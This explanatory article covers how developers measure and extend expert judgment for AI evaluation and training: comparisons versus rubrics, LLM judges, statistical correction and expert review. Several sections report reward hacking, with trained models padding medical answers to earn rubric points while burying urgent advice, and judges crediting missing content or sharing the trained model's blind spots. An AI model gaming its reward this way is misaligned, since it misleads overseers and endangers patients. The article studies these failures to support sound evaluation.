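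Comparative judgment avoids the problem because experts only choose the better of two answers. The psychologist L. L. Thurstone argued in 1927 that people tell two things apart more reliably than they assign a value to one. Experts who compare answers can also apply standards that nobody has written down. But their choices don't include reasons, so a developer needs to know how much the method affects accuracy before giving up the rubric.

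### Scoring and comparing the same legal work

In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had 51 lawyers with a median of 10 years' experience use both methods. The 30 tasks came from BigLaw Bench, a test set from the legal AI company Harvey. One was to redraft an indemnification clause in the client's favour, and another was to answer the arguments in a summary judgment brief.

To test the methods, the researchers needed outputs whose quality ranking didn't depend on either method. They had Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, write outputs at three levels. The prompt named six qualities (analytical depth, precision, completeness, clear reasoning, judgment and nuance) and set all of them to "excellent", "good" or "intermediate". For each task, a lawyer saw one output from each level and either scored all three with Harvey's rubric or chose the better output in each of the three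 pairs. Lawyers alternated between the methods and never used both on the same task. In total, they gave 1,539 scores and made 1,530 choices.

| Measure | Comparisons | Rubrics |
|---|---|---|
| Mean rank correlation with the intended order | 0.908 | 0.150 |
| Win rate of the higher-level output | 66.9% | 54.2% |
| Median time per judgment | 1.9 minutes | 4.7 minutes |

The win rate is the share of pairs in which the higher-level output was preferred or scored higher, counting tied scores as half. Guessing would give 50%.

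Comparisons look almost perfect and rubrics almost useless by rank correlation, but their win rates are only 12.7 percentage points apart. The measures differ because the rank correlation combines many lawyers' judgments. For each task, the researchers pooled all the choices, or averaged all the scores, to rank the three levels once. If there are no ties, the correlation is 1 for the right order, 0.5 if two neighbouring levels are swapped, and 0 on average for a random order.

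Pooling lawyers' choices produces a reliable ranking even when each lawyer is only modestly accurate. Each pair of levels on each task had between 11 and 23 choices. If 17 lawyers each choose the higher level 66.9% of the time, and their errors are independent, the majority is right about 93% of the time. The pooled choices put "good" above "intermediate" on 93% of tasks and "excellent" above "good" on 83%.

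Pooling doesn't improve rubric scores in the same way. As more lawyers apply a rubric, their average converges on whatever the rubric measures. If that isn't the difference between the levels, adding lawyers only makes the wrong ranking more certain. The pooled scores put "excellent" above "intermediate" on just 57% of tasks.

A developer who plans to ask one lawyer about each pair should therefore look at the win rate. On these tasks, single comparisons were more accurate than pairs of rubric scores and took less time, but a third of them still went against the intended order.

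### How much of the advantage came from length

The better outputs were also longer. A typical "excellent" output had twice as many words as the "intermediate" one, and always choosing the longer output would have matched the intended order in 99.3% of pairs.

Yang and colleagues therefore asked 12 of the lawyers to judge 300 of their pairs again, after the model had rewritten the weaker output in each pair to be longer than the "excellent" one. The "excellent" output stayed the same, but its win rate fell from 70.3% to 43.7%.

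Suppose length helps the "excellent" output by L when it is the longer one and hurts it by the same amount when it is the shorter one, while everything else contributes Q. Then

0.703 = 0.5 + Q + L

0.437 = 0.5 + Q − L

so L is 0.133 and Q is 0.070. Length accounts for about 66% of the original advantage over guessing (0.133 / 0.203). The estimate is rough, because the 95% confidence interval for the remaining share runs from 6% to 57%. With outputs of equal length, this model predicts a win rate of 57%, not far above the 54.2% for rubric scores. The two figures come from different sets of pairs, and length may have affected the rubric scores too, but much of the lead could disappear.

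This doesn't prove that the lawyers were biased. Longer legal advice may be better because it covers exceptions that shorter advice leaves out, and the rewritten outputs may have been better than the ones they replaced. In the original pairs, lawyers also weren't noticeably more likely to choose the higher level when the difference in length was larger.

Lawyers with at least 20 years in practice matched the intended order in only 55.7% of comparisons, while those with three years or less matched it in 74.6%. The groups are small (seven and three lawyers), but if the difference is real, the most senior lawyers may have valued something other than the thoroughness the prompt asked for. In that case, the intended order would be a poor substitute for expert judgment.

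### Whether the rubrics were to blame

The rubrics usually did not distinguish "excellent" outputs from "intermediate" ones. When the researchers compared the two one criterion at a time, both received the same points in 75.4% of cases. The "excellent" output received more in 14.1% and fewer in 10.5%. The same capable model wrote all the outputs, so most of them probably contained the basic content that the rubrics checked.

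The researchers also classified 84 criteria from five of the rubrics. Four-fifths matched one of the six qualities in the prompt, mostly completeness. A lawyer who noticed that one memo took a firm position and another hedged would often have had no criterion for recording the difference. Different rubrics might have done better.

Nagl adds that nobody had checked these rubrics against graded answers. The prompt also raised or lowered all six qualities together, whereas real legal answers often differ in which issues they cover, and rubrics are good at detecting those differences. Yang and colleagues tried outputs that were strong in some qualities and weak in others, but only with an LLM judge. The judge still did better with comparisons, at 58% against 45%.

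Subtracting penalties caused a further problem when GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model, applied the rubrics. From the lowest level to the highest, average points earned rose from 9.4 to 9.9 to 10.3, but average penalties also rose, from 1.9 to 2.3 to 3.0. The totals were 7.5, 7.6 and 7.3, so the "excellent" outputs came last. Without the penalties, "excellent" outputs outscored "intermediate" ones on 83% of tasks instead of 37%. A longer answer gives a grader more places to find fault. Removing the penalties from the lawyers' own scores made little difference.

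The experiment is good evidence that these rubrics missed differences lawyers could see. It is weaker evidence about rubrics in general, because the outputs differed in ways these rubrics were not written to measure.

### Comparing with a rubric in hand

There are reasons other than accuracy to use a rubric. Nagl points out that a preference ranks an answer among others but gives no grade that would hold in a different group of answers. It also gives the candidate no reasons, whereas German examination law requires examiners to state the essential ones. A written scheme can also make graders more consistent. In one German mock exam, the spread between graders was 2.94 points with a point scheme and 5.25 without it.

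Criteria don't guarantee that a grader will notice a fatal error. In a Polish study that Nagl reviews, a model wrote three judgments for the exam taken by candidates for the public-procurement appeals board. The examiners failed all three, giving them 8 to 37 points out of 100. An LLM judge that had the official criteria and the correct legal analysis gave them 85 to 90.

Nagl objects only to comparisons made without reasons, and a grader can consult a rubric while comparing two answers. On four American law school exams, an LLM judge that compared answers using a rubric agreed with the professors' grades about as well as one that scored each answer by the rubric. In a fuller version, which Nagl describes as untested, the grader would compare each answer with fixed examples and give a reason for every criterion.

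### Who should write the criteria

If experts don't have time to write rubrics, a model can write them, but the results depend heavily on what the model has to work from. *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested models that had only the user's request. The researchers collected 1,147 pairs of responses with known human preferences and gave LLM judges criteria written either by a model or by people. The people also worked from the request alone. Two of them separately drafted yes-or-no criteria, and a senior reviewer merged the drafts.

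The model DeepSeek-v3.2 chose the preferred response in 57.8% of pairs when it used its own criteria and in 84.9% when it used the human criteria. The gap is 27 percentage points, which Zhang and colleagues report as 27%, and the relative improvement is 47%. Across seven judges, the gap ranged from 22.1 to 28.3 points.

The models often missed what a request implied. One user asked what the savings would be on "120000 for 30 year", without giving an interest rate. The human criteria required the response to ask for the rate. The model's criteria checked the arithmetic, so they favoured a response that had assumed 3%. Five methods of generating rubrics recovered only 26% to 54% of the human criteria. Sampling more model-written criteria barely helped, but just two human criteria per request brought one judge to 75.4%.

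The pairs were unusually hard because Zhang and colleagues favoured ones where the worse response was longer, better formatted or more confident. Without a rubric, some judges did worse than guessing. The gap is probably smaller on ordinary responses.

Even with human criteria, judges still got about 15% of the verdicts wrong, partly because they treated essential requirements as optional. In one case, the rubric required a complete piece of replacement code. The judge noted that one response didn't provide it, then chose that response for its better explanation.

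Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Support Vector Rubrics*, nearly closed the gap between an LLM judge's own criteria and human-written ones without asking anyone to write criteria. They had a model propose criteria that separated the preferred response from the other in about 36,600 pairs with known preferences. They then learned a weight for each criterion and looked for more where the existing ones failed. The system selects six criteria for each new request. With these criteria, an LLM judge was right on 82.8% of RubricBench pairs, compared with 83.1% using the human-written criteria and 59.0% using its own.

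Comparing responses and weighting criteria unequally both matter when writing a rubric. Accuracy fell to 73.5% when the model described what makes a good response instead of what separates two responses, and to 64.3% when the six selected criteria had equal weights. A poor rubric can also make a judge perform worse than it would with none. On three broader test sets, the judge scored 87.0% with no rubric, 78.5% with criteria it had written itself and 87.2% with the learned ones.

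The method saves people from writing criteria but still depends on their judgment. Sun and colleagues say they used no human annotations, yet their training data came from HelpSteer3, which its creators describe as human-annotated preferences. RubricBench took some of its pairs from the same dataset. Sun and colleagues removed overlapping text, but the remaining pairs may still reflect the same annotators' preferences, so the method's criteria might do less well on other data. They trailed the human-written criteria most on safety, at 83.8% against 92.5%. The two sets of criteria were equally accurate overall but led to different verdicts on 26.8% of the pairs, so they may not capture the same standard.

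Experts often approve of machine-written criteria when they read them. In the *ConRub-Med* experiment, two medical experts rated 99.3% of the criteria that three models had agreed on as clinically relevant, compared with about 86% of those from a single model. But they reviewed criteria for only 17 questions and did not assess whether any were missing. *ConRub-Med* acknowledges that requiring all three models to agree can exclude a useful criterion that only one proposed.

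The evidence from business education is similar. In *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines*, Patel, Hosanagar and colleagues (2026) used models to write rubrics for 615 questions from business school cases. Three people experienced in grading such work wrote their own rubrics and graded answers before seeing the models' rubrics. They found all the models' rubrics acceptable or mainly acceptable, but this check covered only ten assignments, and the automated scores correlated only moderately (0.54) with the graders' own. More importantly, the models had drawn the criteria from instructors' written solutions, so experts had already decided what a good answer contained.

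These findings conflict less than they seem to, because the criteria were drawn from different material. The models in RubricBench had to work out the standard from the request, whereas the business rubrics started from an expert's solution and Sun's from thousands of preferences. *Rubrics as Rewards* also found that machine-written criteria did better when the model had a reference answer. Where the expert has already supplied an answer or a set of comparisons, a model can reasonably draft the criteria. But the expert's approval doesn't show that the draft will separate good answers from bad ones. That has to be tested on actual pairs of answers.

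### Credit for content that isn't there

Training puts more pressure on a rubric than testing does, because a model that makes thousands of attempts will find any easy way to earn points. *MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, 2026) gives the example of a patient with a stent who asks how often to have check-ups and whether the answer depends on the region. One criterion requires the response to ask where the patient lives. The model's response only mentions that guidelines differ between regions, but the LLM judge gives it the credit.

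To measure how common this was, Fan and Yoon took 1,000 responses that had earned credit for a criterion and had another model delete the content the criterion required, leaving the general remarks. GPT-4o-mini still gave credit to 82.0% of the responses it had credited before, and GPT-5.4-mini to 69.8%. When the deletion removed only general remarks, the figures were 93.1% and 95.0%. Deleting the required content therefore reduced credit, but by far less than it should have.

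One false award can make training reinforce a response it should discourage. In a common method, the model writes several responses to a prompt and learns to favour those that score above the group's average. Suppose four responses should score 0.4, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.4, but the judge wrongly adds 0.2 to the first. The average rises from 0.45 to 0.50, and the first response moves from 0.05 below average to 0.10 above it, so training makes that response more likely instead of less.

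When Fan and Yoon trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on HealthBench, the reward rose while the scores from a panel of three stronger judges fell. To fix this, they had the training judge rate whether the response meets the criterion, whether it contains the required content and whether the evidence supports it, and they counted only the lowest rating. Along with other changes, including clearer criteria, this raised accuracy on PubMedQA, a medical test, by 6 to 20 percentage points over training with a fixed judge. The experiment doesn't show how much of that gain came from the new scoring rule.

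### Higher scores, worse answers

A rubric can also mislead training even when each verdict is correct. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) trained the small model Qwen3-4B on medical questions with the usual weighted sum, then scored it on HealthBench in two ways. Coverage was its score on the detailed criteria for each conversation, the kind of rubric it had trained on. Appropriateness was its score on criteria that physicians had agreed on and that were kept out of training, such as whether an emergency referral is clear.

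Coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1, while appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. When a user wrote "My baby has a fever", the trained model replied with almost 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for the case, one of which was that the response should not bury the referral in text.

Length alone didn't explain the fall, since cutting the answers by 42% left appropriateness about the same. To find the incentive, the researchers edited the untrained model's answers to 300 cases. Naming an extra medical item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9. A model could therefore omit the most important advice and more than make up the lost reward by naming an extra item.

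The researchers then put related criteria into groups, and a model earns a group's credit only if it meets every criterion in the group. Suppose a model meets two criteria in a group 90% of the time and a harder one 10% of the time. If these chances are independent, it earns the group's credit 8.1% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1). Raising the hard criterion to 20% doubles that to 16.2%, while raising an easy one to 100% increases it only to 9%. Under a weighted sum with equal weights, a ten-point improvement on any of the three raises the expected score by the same amount.

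Without its penalty, the rubric gave the dangerous bicarbonate answer 0.60, partly because it warned about rapid correction. If the safe dose and the warning are grouped so that the warning gets no credit without the safe dose, the score falls to 0.35.

Grouping the criteria without changing their wording recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness. The full method also gives each group a condition that cancels its credit, such as delaying urgent care. It raised appropriateness to 36.8 and coverage to 35.0, both better than the weighted sum, but appropriateness was still far below the untrained model's 54.1.

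An LLM judge produced all these scores, so they don't show how clinicians would rate the answers. Two judges that saw no rubric also preferred the untrained model's medical answers, in 66% and 94% of pairs, but both almost always preferred the trained model's creative and other writing. Adding up scores for separate criteria may do the most harm in fields like medicine, where one decision can matter more than everything else in the answer.

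Yes-or-no criteria also encourage a model to guess, because a false statement scores the same as saying nothing. *ConRub-Med* tested a score of +1 for correct content, 0 for missing content and −1 for wrong content. The average result on six medical tests rose from 49.3 to 51.5, but the researchers trained each version only once. The training reward was lower than with yes-or-no scoring, though the two rewards aren't directly comparable because only one deducts points.

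### Compare first, then explain

A developer can use comparisons to find out what an expert values and criteria to make it checkable. For example, a physician first chooses the better of two answers and records whether either is acceptable, since even the better one may recommend a dangerous dose. The physician then names the difference that decided the choice and marks the passage where it appears. If they filled in criteria first, they might simply choose the answer with the higher score.

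The developer, or a model, turns these reasons into criteria and tests them on pairs not used in the drafting. Suppose the physician judges 150 pairs at five minutes each, which takes 12.5 hours. The criteria come from the reasons given for 100 of the pairs, and the other 50 are used to test them. If the rubric favours the physician's choice in 36 of those 50, they agree 72% of the time. To provide a comparison for that figure, a second physician can judge the same 50 pairs in about four hours. If the two physicians agree on 45, the rubric lacks something that their judgments share. If they agree on only 37, the rubric already matches the first physician almost as well as a colleague does.

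The 14 pairs on which the rubric and the physician differ are the most useful to discuss. The better answer may have a merit that no criterion covers. Several minor points may also have outweighed a wrong dose in the rubric's score, in which case the developer should change the weights or group the criteria. Or the physician may decide that the first choice was wrong, perhaps because the longer answer looked more thorough. To reveal a habit of favoring longer answers, the test should include enough pairs in which the shorter answer contains the better advice. After any revision, the developer needs new pairs, because the revised rubric will fit the old ones too well.

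Before training, the developer can repeat Fan and Yoon's deletion test by removing the required sentence from some answers that earned credit. If the judge still awards the points, the criterion needs clearer wording or a stronger judge.

Comparisons can also help during training when the rubric gives every response to a prompt the same score, which leaves the model nothing to learn from. *ConRub-Med* used an LLM judge to compare pairs of tied responses in both orders and kept only the preferences that stayed the same. Medical results barely changed, but the average on three general tests rose from 63.0 to 74.3. Most of that gain came from one instruction-following test, and there was only one training run, so it may not recur.

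The physician should also compare answers from the old and new models without knowing which is which and without seeing the rubric. If the rubric score has risen but the physician prefers the old answers, the developer should stop training and find out which criteria the new answers are exploiting.

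## Extending an expert's standard with automated graders

A physician can grade about a dozen answers an hour, but a training run may need tens of thousands of grades. An LLM judge can apply the physician's standard to most of the answers, while the physician checks how well it does so. The judge will make mistakes, so the developer has to learn which ones and how much they distort the results.

### Adjusting the judge and testing it

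Suppose a developer wants 10,000 medical answers graded pass or fail. A physician first grades 400 other answers drawn at random from the same source, which takes about 33 hours at five minutes each. The developer randomly splits these 400 into a tuning set and a test set of 200 each.

The developer uses the tuning set to adjust the judge. They run the judge on it, read the answers on which the judge and the physician differ, and change the judge's instructions, its examples or the model behind it. They can also fine-tune a model for judging. Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026) write in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* that developers often prefer fine-tuning because a small fine-tuned judge can outperform a prompted frontier model and is less prone to common biases.

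The judge should grade the test set only after the developer has finished adjusting it. A developer who tries fifty versions of the instructions will find one that matches the physician unusually well on the tuning set, partly by luck, and only fresh answers can show how much of the match was real. If the judge does badly on the test set, the developer can adjust it again, but the physician should then grade new answers for the next test.

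A judge that does well enough can grade the 10,000 answers. The physician keeps grading a small random sample of new answers without seeing the judge's verdicts, because the model's answers may change in ways the judge handles badly.

### Reporting errors by type and severity

Choosing between judges by a single agreement figure can lead to the wrong choice. *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) compares two judges on 1,000 model responses, 83 of which violated a policy. The kappas in the table are calculated from the published counts.

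| | Stricter judge | More lenient judge |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the reference labels | 85% | 90% |
| Kappa | 0.38 | 0.42 |
| Violations caught | 63 of 83 (76%) | 47 of 83 (57%) |
| Acceptable responses wrongly flagged | 133 of 917 (15%) | 69 of 917 (8%) |

The lenient judge has higher agreement and a higher kappa, but it misses 36 violations, while the stricter one misses 20. Collot and colleagues recommend averaging the share of violations caught and the share of acceptable responses cleared. The stricter judge scores 81% on this measure and the lenient one 75%. Unlike overall agreement, this average does not depend on how common violations are.

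It treats the two kinds of error as equally important, which they may not be. The stricter judge catches 16 more violations but raises 64 more false alarms, so it is the better choice if a missed violation is worse than four false alarms. The developer should therefore report both error rates and let the people affected by the errors choose.

The average also doesn't separate dangerous violations from trivial ones. The expert has to record the type and severity of each error so that the developer can report, for example, how many wrong doses the judge missed and how many of those could have harmed a patient. A random sample usually contains too few dangerous errors to measure how often the judge misses them. If 2% of answers contain a dangerous error, a sample of 200 will include about four. A judge that catches only 47% of dangerous errors would still have about a 5% chance of catching all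 four.

The physician can instead collect a separate set of, say, 60 answers with dangerous errors. If the judge catches all 60, the developer can rule out a detection rate below 95% at the usual 95% confidence level. The developer should not use this set to estimate the overall pass rate, because dangerous answers are far more common in it than in real use.

### How closely judges match experts

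*Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams* (Lasik, Pokrywka and colleagues, 2026) found substantial disagreement between a model used as a grader and medical experts. The researchers turned multiple-choice exam questions into open ones and had DeepSeek-V4-Pro grade the answers. Medical experts, who could see the official answers, graded a sample of answers from four other models. The researchers then removed invalid questions and one expert whose verdicts differed sharply from the others', which left 743 verdicts. The kappa between DeepSeek and the experts was 0.649, compared with 0.921 among the remaining experts on a small set of shared items.

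The experts passed 220 of the answers and the judge passed 270. Together with the kappa, these totals imply that the judge alone passed about 83 answers (11%) and the experts alone about 33 (4%). The judge therefore failed about 15% of the answers that the experts accepted and passed about 16% of those they rejected. Although these rates are nearly equal, the judge passed too many answers overall because the experts rejected about 70% of them, leaving more answers to pass wrongly than to fail wrongly.

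A senior physician reviewed 74 of the disagreements. Some answers added something false to a correct response, some used medical terms that do not exist, and some addressed a valid reading of the question that the official answer did not cover. According to Lasik and colleagues, the experts focused on errors that mattered clinically or linguistically, while the judge relied more on overlap with the official answer. Such a judge might pass a bicarbonate answer that recommends 150 mEq and then adds a dangerous dose of potassium.

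An automated judge did much better in a study of how AI agents reason about scientific problems. In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model, label steps in the agents' reasoning traces, for instance as a hypothesis, a test or a change of belief, and support each label with a quotation. On 25 traces, people agreed with one another 92.6% of the time and with the model 95.7%.

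Before this comparison, an expert had repeatedly revised the instructions and labels until the model's output matched the expert's reading. That is a sensible way to build a judge, but it makes high agreement more likely. The judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, was also one of the three models the researchers were studying, and 25 traces are too few to show whether it judged its own reasoning differently.

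OpenAI's *GDPval* tests models on whole pieces of professional work, such as slide decks and spreadsheets. For this test, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) asked experts in 44 occupations to compare unlabelled work by people and models. Each comparison took over an hour on average, so the team also built an automated grader based on GPT-5. The grader agreed with experts 65.7% of the time, while experts agreed with each other 70.8% of the time. Both figures count a tie against a clear preference as half agreement. Random choices would produce 50% agreement if nobody declared ties. By that baseline, the grader achieved about three-quarters of the experts' agreement beyond chance.

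The grader, itself an OpenAI model, agreed less with experts on work by capable OpenAI models. The team also marked 12 of the 220 public tasks as ungradable, some because they required internet access that the grader lacked. Patwardhan and colleagues do not consider the grader a full substitute for comparison by experts, which they still recommend.

The three studies used different measures, so their figures can't be used to rank the judges. But the differences between the tasks suggest that a judge is safer to use when the task depends on careful reading than when it depends on expert knowledge. Labelling a reasoning step mostly requires attention to the text, whereas a false addition to a medical answer is hard to notice without knowing medicine.

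### Matching people who may be wrong

All three studies used human verdicts as the standard, but a judge can match those verdicts without being right. Baumartz, Mehler and colleagues (2026) make this point in *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles*, a study of automated essay scoring. They had 15 open-weight models grade 631 German students' answers in economics and medicine. They replaced one human rater at a time with a model and measured whether agreement within the group fell. For 91 of 103 criteria, at least one combination of model and prompt could replace a rater without lowering agreement.

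Suppose three raters grade the bicarbonate answer, and two approve the 780 mEq dose. Only one of the three pairs of raters agrees. If a model that also approves the dose replaces the dissenter, all three pairs agree, but the group has lost its only correct verdict. Now suppose all three raters approve the dose, and a model that rejects it replaces one of them. Agreement falls from three pairs to one, even though only the model is correct.

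The raters in the study often disagreed with one another, which makes it easier for a model to match them. Their agreement was at least tentatively acceptable on only 5 of the 31 economics criteria and 32 of the 72 medical ones. The figure of 91 criteria is also a best case, because Baumartz and colleagues tried an average of about 200 replacements per criterion, and 85% of all replacements lowered agreement. They recommend checking a model against human ratings for each task and criterion before using it.

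To find out whether a judge is right, the developer needs labels better than ordinary ratings, such as adjudicated verdicts or cases with a known outcome. These cost more, but a few hundred can test every judge the developer considers.

### When the judge shares the model's blind spots

Some of a judge's random mistakes cancel out over thousands of rewards, but training reinforces the mistakes that the judge shares with the model. If both treat the full bicarbonate dose as correct, the judge gives a high reward to every answer that recommends it, and the model makes the error more often.

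*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports that LLM judges favour models similar to themselves, and that models' mistakes become more alike as their capabilities grow. Replacing a weak judge with a stronger one may therefore improve verdicts on average but help little with the errors the trained model still makes, because the stronger judge may share them.

Validation can miss errors that the judge shares with the model in training if the expert grades answers from other models. Suppose a judge catches 80% of the wrong answers in a mixed sample but only 40% of those from the model in training. A physician who grades only the mixed sample will approve the judge. The physician should instead grade answers from the model that the judge will grade, including many that the judge passed, since the shared errors are among them. A judge from another developer may help,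 but it needs the same test.

### Correcting the judge's average

Even a validated judge usually gives a biased pass rate. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) notes that developers typically report this rate without correcting it or giving a confidence interval. Developers can improve the judge, or leave it as it is and use expert labels to correct the pass rate for its bias. Statisticians call the second approach prediction-powered inference. *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) extends it to ranking systems and tests it on a public benchmark and in a live comparison of two versions of a product.

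If a pass counts as 1 and a fail as 0, the simplest form is

estimate = judge's average over all items + average of (expert − judge) on the labelled sample

The second term estimates how far the judge's average is from the expert's. Adding it removes the judge's bias, however good or bad the judge is, as long as the labelled items are a random sample of the same kind of item. If they were chosen because they looked doubtful, the correction would be wrong.

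In the medical example, suppose the judge passes 80% of the 10,000 answers. Of the 200 test answers that both graded, 11% pass only with the judge and 4% only with the physician, about the same shares as in the Polish study. The average difference between the physician's grades and the judge's is 0.04 − 0.11 = −0.07, so the estimate of the physician's pass rate is 80 − 7 = 73%.

The judge's verdicts help because they show whether the test answers are typical. Suppose those 200 happened to be easy, so that the judge passed 83% of them and the physician 76%. The physician's labels alone would give an estimated pass rate of 76%, but the average difference would still be −7 points, so the corrected estimate would remain 73%.

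The precision of the estimate depends mostly on how often judge and physician differ. Their difference is −1 on 11% of the test answers, +1 on 4% and 0 on the rest. Its average square is 0.15, and subtracting the square of its mean, 0.0049, gives a variance of 0.1451. The judge's own average adds a little uncertainty. Using the formula that Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) give in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*,

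standard error = √(0.1451/200 + 0.80 × 0.20/10,000) ≈ 0.027

With the physician's 200 labels alone, the standard error would be √(0.73 × 0.27/200) ≈ 0.031, or 3.1 points. Adding the judge's 10,000 verdicts lowers it to 2.7 points, which would take about 266 expert labels without the judge. The verdicts therefore save 66 labels, or five and a half hours of the physician's time. Having the judge grade another 100,000 answers would barely reduce the standard error, because 98% of the remaining variance comes from the 200 expert labels.

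A judge that agrees with the physician more often saves far more labels. Suppose it passes 76% of the 10,000 answers. On 4% of the test set, it passes an answer that the physician fails, and on 1% the physician passes an answer that it fails. The estimate is again 73%, but the standard error is 1.6 points, so the 200 labels give the same precision as about 747 physician labels without a judge. Cutting disagreement from 15% to 5% raises the saving from 66 labels to 547.

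If the judge disagrees with the physician on more than about 20% of these answers, the simple estimate is less precise than one based on the physician's labels alone. A tuned version of the method avoids this by giving the judge less weight when its verdicts are less informative. In the example with 15% disagreement, the best weight is about 0.65, which lowers the standard error to 2.5 points. The 200 physician labels then give the same precision as about 307 would without the judge.

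*Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) shows that a judge no more accurate than the model it grades cannot reduce the number of expert labels needed by more than half, so matching 400 expert labels still takes at least 200. In practice, Dorner and colleagues found even smaller savings. The closer judge in the example saves more than half because it agrees with the physician on 95% of answers, while the model is right on only 73%. A developer testing the strongest model available may have no judge more accurate than that model.

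This method corrects an average but does not correct individual training rewards. With 15% disagreement, the physician would reject about 1,100 of the 8,000 answers that the judge passed and accept about 400 of the 2,000 that it failed, but the correction does not show which answers these are. Subtracting 0.07 from every reward would not help, because training compares responses with one another and the differences between their rewards would stay the same. To improve individual rewards, the developer has to improve the judge or send more answers to the expert.

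### When experts need to check again

Expert labels on one model's answers can be badly misleading about how well an automated grader judges another's. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) tested this on biology questions with known answers. Two small models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5, answered the questions, and a larger model, Mistral Large, judged the answers. The judge's score was the share of correct answers it passed plus the share of wrong answers it failed, minus 1, so guessing scores 0 and a perfect judge scores 1. Mistral Large scored 0.38 on Qwen's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma's.

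Gemma was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen, but the judge's raw verdicts put it 12.7 points behind. When Fiedler corrected both models' results with one shared set of error rates, Gemma appeared to be 33 points behind, with a 95% confidence interval from 19 to 49. That correction divides by the judge's score, so a low score magnifies any mismatch between the models. Prediction-powered inference with separate labels for each model put Gemma ahead by 14.9 points, which overstated its lead.

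A second judge, Gemma 4, was also much worse on Gemma 3's answers than on Qwen's, so choosing a judge from another family would not have avoided the problem. Fiedler recommends reporting the judge's error rates separately for each model, with confidence intervals, and making weaker claims when the rates are poor or unstable. Even these checks would not detect a difference between the answers experts labelled and those the model gives later.

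A new kind of task also needs new labels. In the essay study, the best combination of model and prompt varied from task to task. A judge that a physician has tested on adult doses may miss errors in children's doses, which also depend on weight and age.

New checks are most needed when a model is trained against the judge, because training favours whatever the judge accepts, including its mistakes. Suppose the judge's pass rate rises from 80% to 90% during training. If the developer keeps the old correction of −7 points, the estimate rises from 73% to 83%. But a physician who grades new answers might find that 22% of them pass only with the judge and 2% pass only with the physician. The correction should then be −20 points and the estimate 70%, so the model has become slightly worse while its reward has risen. A hundred new labels, or about eight hours of work, would usually reveal a change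 this large in the correction, but not one of two or three points.

The amount of new expert work depends on what has changed:

| Change | What the developer needs |
|---|---|
| New judge or new instructions for it | No new labels at first: the new judge grades the stored answers that experts have already labelled |
| New model to grade | Expert labels on a random sample of that model's answers |
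| New kind of task | Expert labels on the new task, and a check that the criteria still fit |
| Training that uses the judge's verdicts as rewards | Expert labels on the current model's answers at intervals during training, and again before release |

Stored labels become less useful as a test each time the developer chooses a judge because it did well on them, since they become more like a tuning set. The next test then needs fresh labels.

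### Reducing expert review in stages

A prescribing pilot in Utah reduces expert review as an AI system builds a track record. The system, made by Doctronic, renews existing prescriptions for 192 drugs that treat chronic conditions such as hypertension and diabetes. According to Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*, physicians review its output in real time for the first 250 patients and after the fact for the next 1,000. The law firm Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now* instead describes a review of the first 250 renewals in each class of drug, followed by random checks of about 10%.

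Patients have less protection at each stage. When physicians review prescriptions afterward instead of approving them in advance, a patient may use a wrongly prescribed drug before a physician corrects the error. Once physicians review only a sample, they may never see most errors. This is easier to accept for renewing a drug that a patient already takes than for starting one that can do serious harm within hours. Even if physicians find no serious error in the first 250 cases, the true rate could still be about 1.2%.

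In the law firm's account, the count starts again for each class of drug, so success with blood pressure drugs does not reduce the review of antidepressants. A developer could apply the same rule to an LLM judge by restarting full review for each new kind of task and each new model. The developer should also set an acceptable error rate before each reduction in review, because a system can reach its 250th case and still make too many mistakes.

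## A few experts or a large contractor pool

A developer who needs 10,000 medical answers judged can contract directly with five physicians or buy the judgments from a data company. The physicians can agree on a standard in one call but need months to finish, while the data company can put 300 people on the job within days.

Those 300 people may be generalist raters, or they may hold the same credentials as the five physicians. Generalists often lack the knowledge to judge a specialist answer. Physicians have it, but in a large pool they may lack the time, continuity and information to use it well.

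| | A few known experts | Pool of credentialed people | Pool of generalists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on specialist work | High if the developer has tested each person | Varies with the person and the project | Low without help |
| Cost per usable verdict | Lowest when errors are expensive | Depends on pay and turnover | Lowest when errors are cheap or the task is simple |
| Speed | Months | Days or weeks | Days |
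| Breadth | A few specialties and languages | Many specialties | Many languages and kinds of user |
| Consistency | High, but a shared habit may go unnoticed | Depends on written guidelines | Depends on written guidelines |
| Security | Few people see the material | Many people and the vendor see it | Many people and the vendor see it |
| Dependence | One departure can stop the work | The vendor can fail or cancel | The vendor can fail or cancel |

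### What a usable verdict costs

Hourly pay is a poor guide to cost, because someone may have to check and redo a cheap verdict, and some errors survive anyway. If u is the share of finished verdicts that are still wrong and v is the damage one such error does, then

cost per verdict = first judgment + review + rework + u × v

Suppose a rater earns $25 an hour and needs 12 minutes per answer, including time to look things up. Two reviewers at the same hourly rate each spend six minutes per answer. An expert earns $150 an hour and needs five minutes per answer, and a second expert judges a random tenth of the answers without seeing the first expert's verdicts.

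The accuracy figures are assumptions. The rater is right on 70% of answers. Each reviewer corrects 30% of the wrong verdicts and wrongly changes 5% of the right ones, and every change takes another 12 minutes of paid work. Each expert is right on 90% of answers, and their errors are independent. When the two experts disagree, they discuss the case for five minutes and always reach the right verdict.

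| Per answer | Rater and two reviewers | Expert and sampled second opinion |
|---|---|---|
| First judgment | $5.00 | $12.50 |
| Review | $5.00 | $1.25 |
| Rework | $1.18 | $0.45 |
| Total spending | $11.18 | $14.20 |
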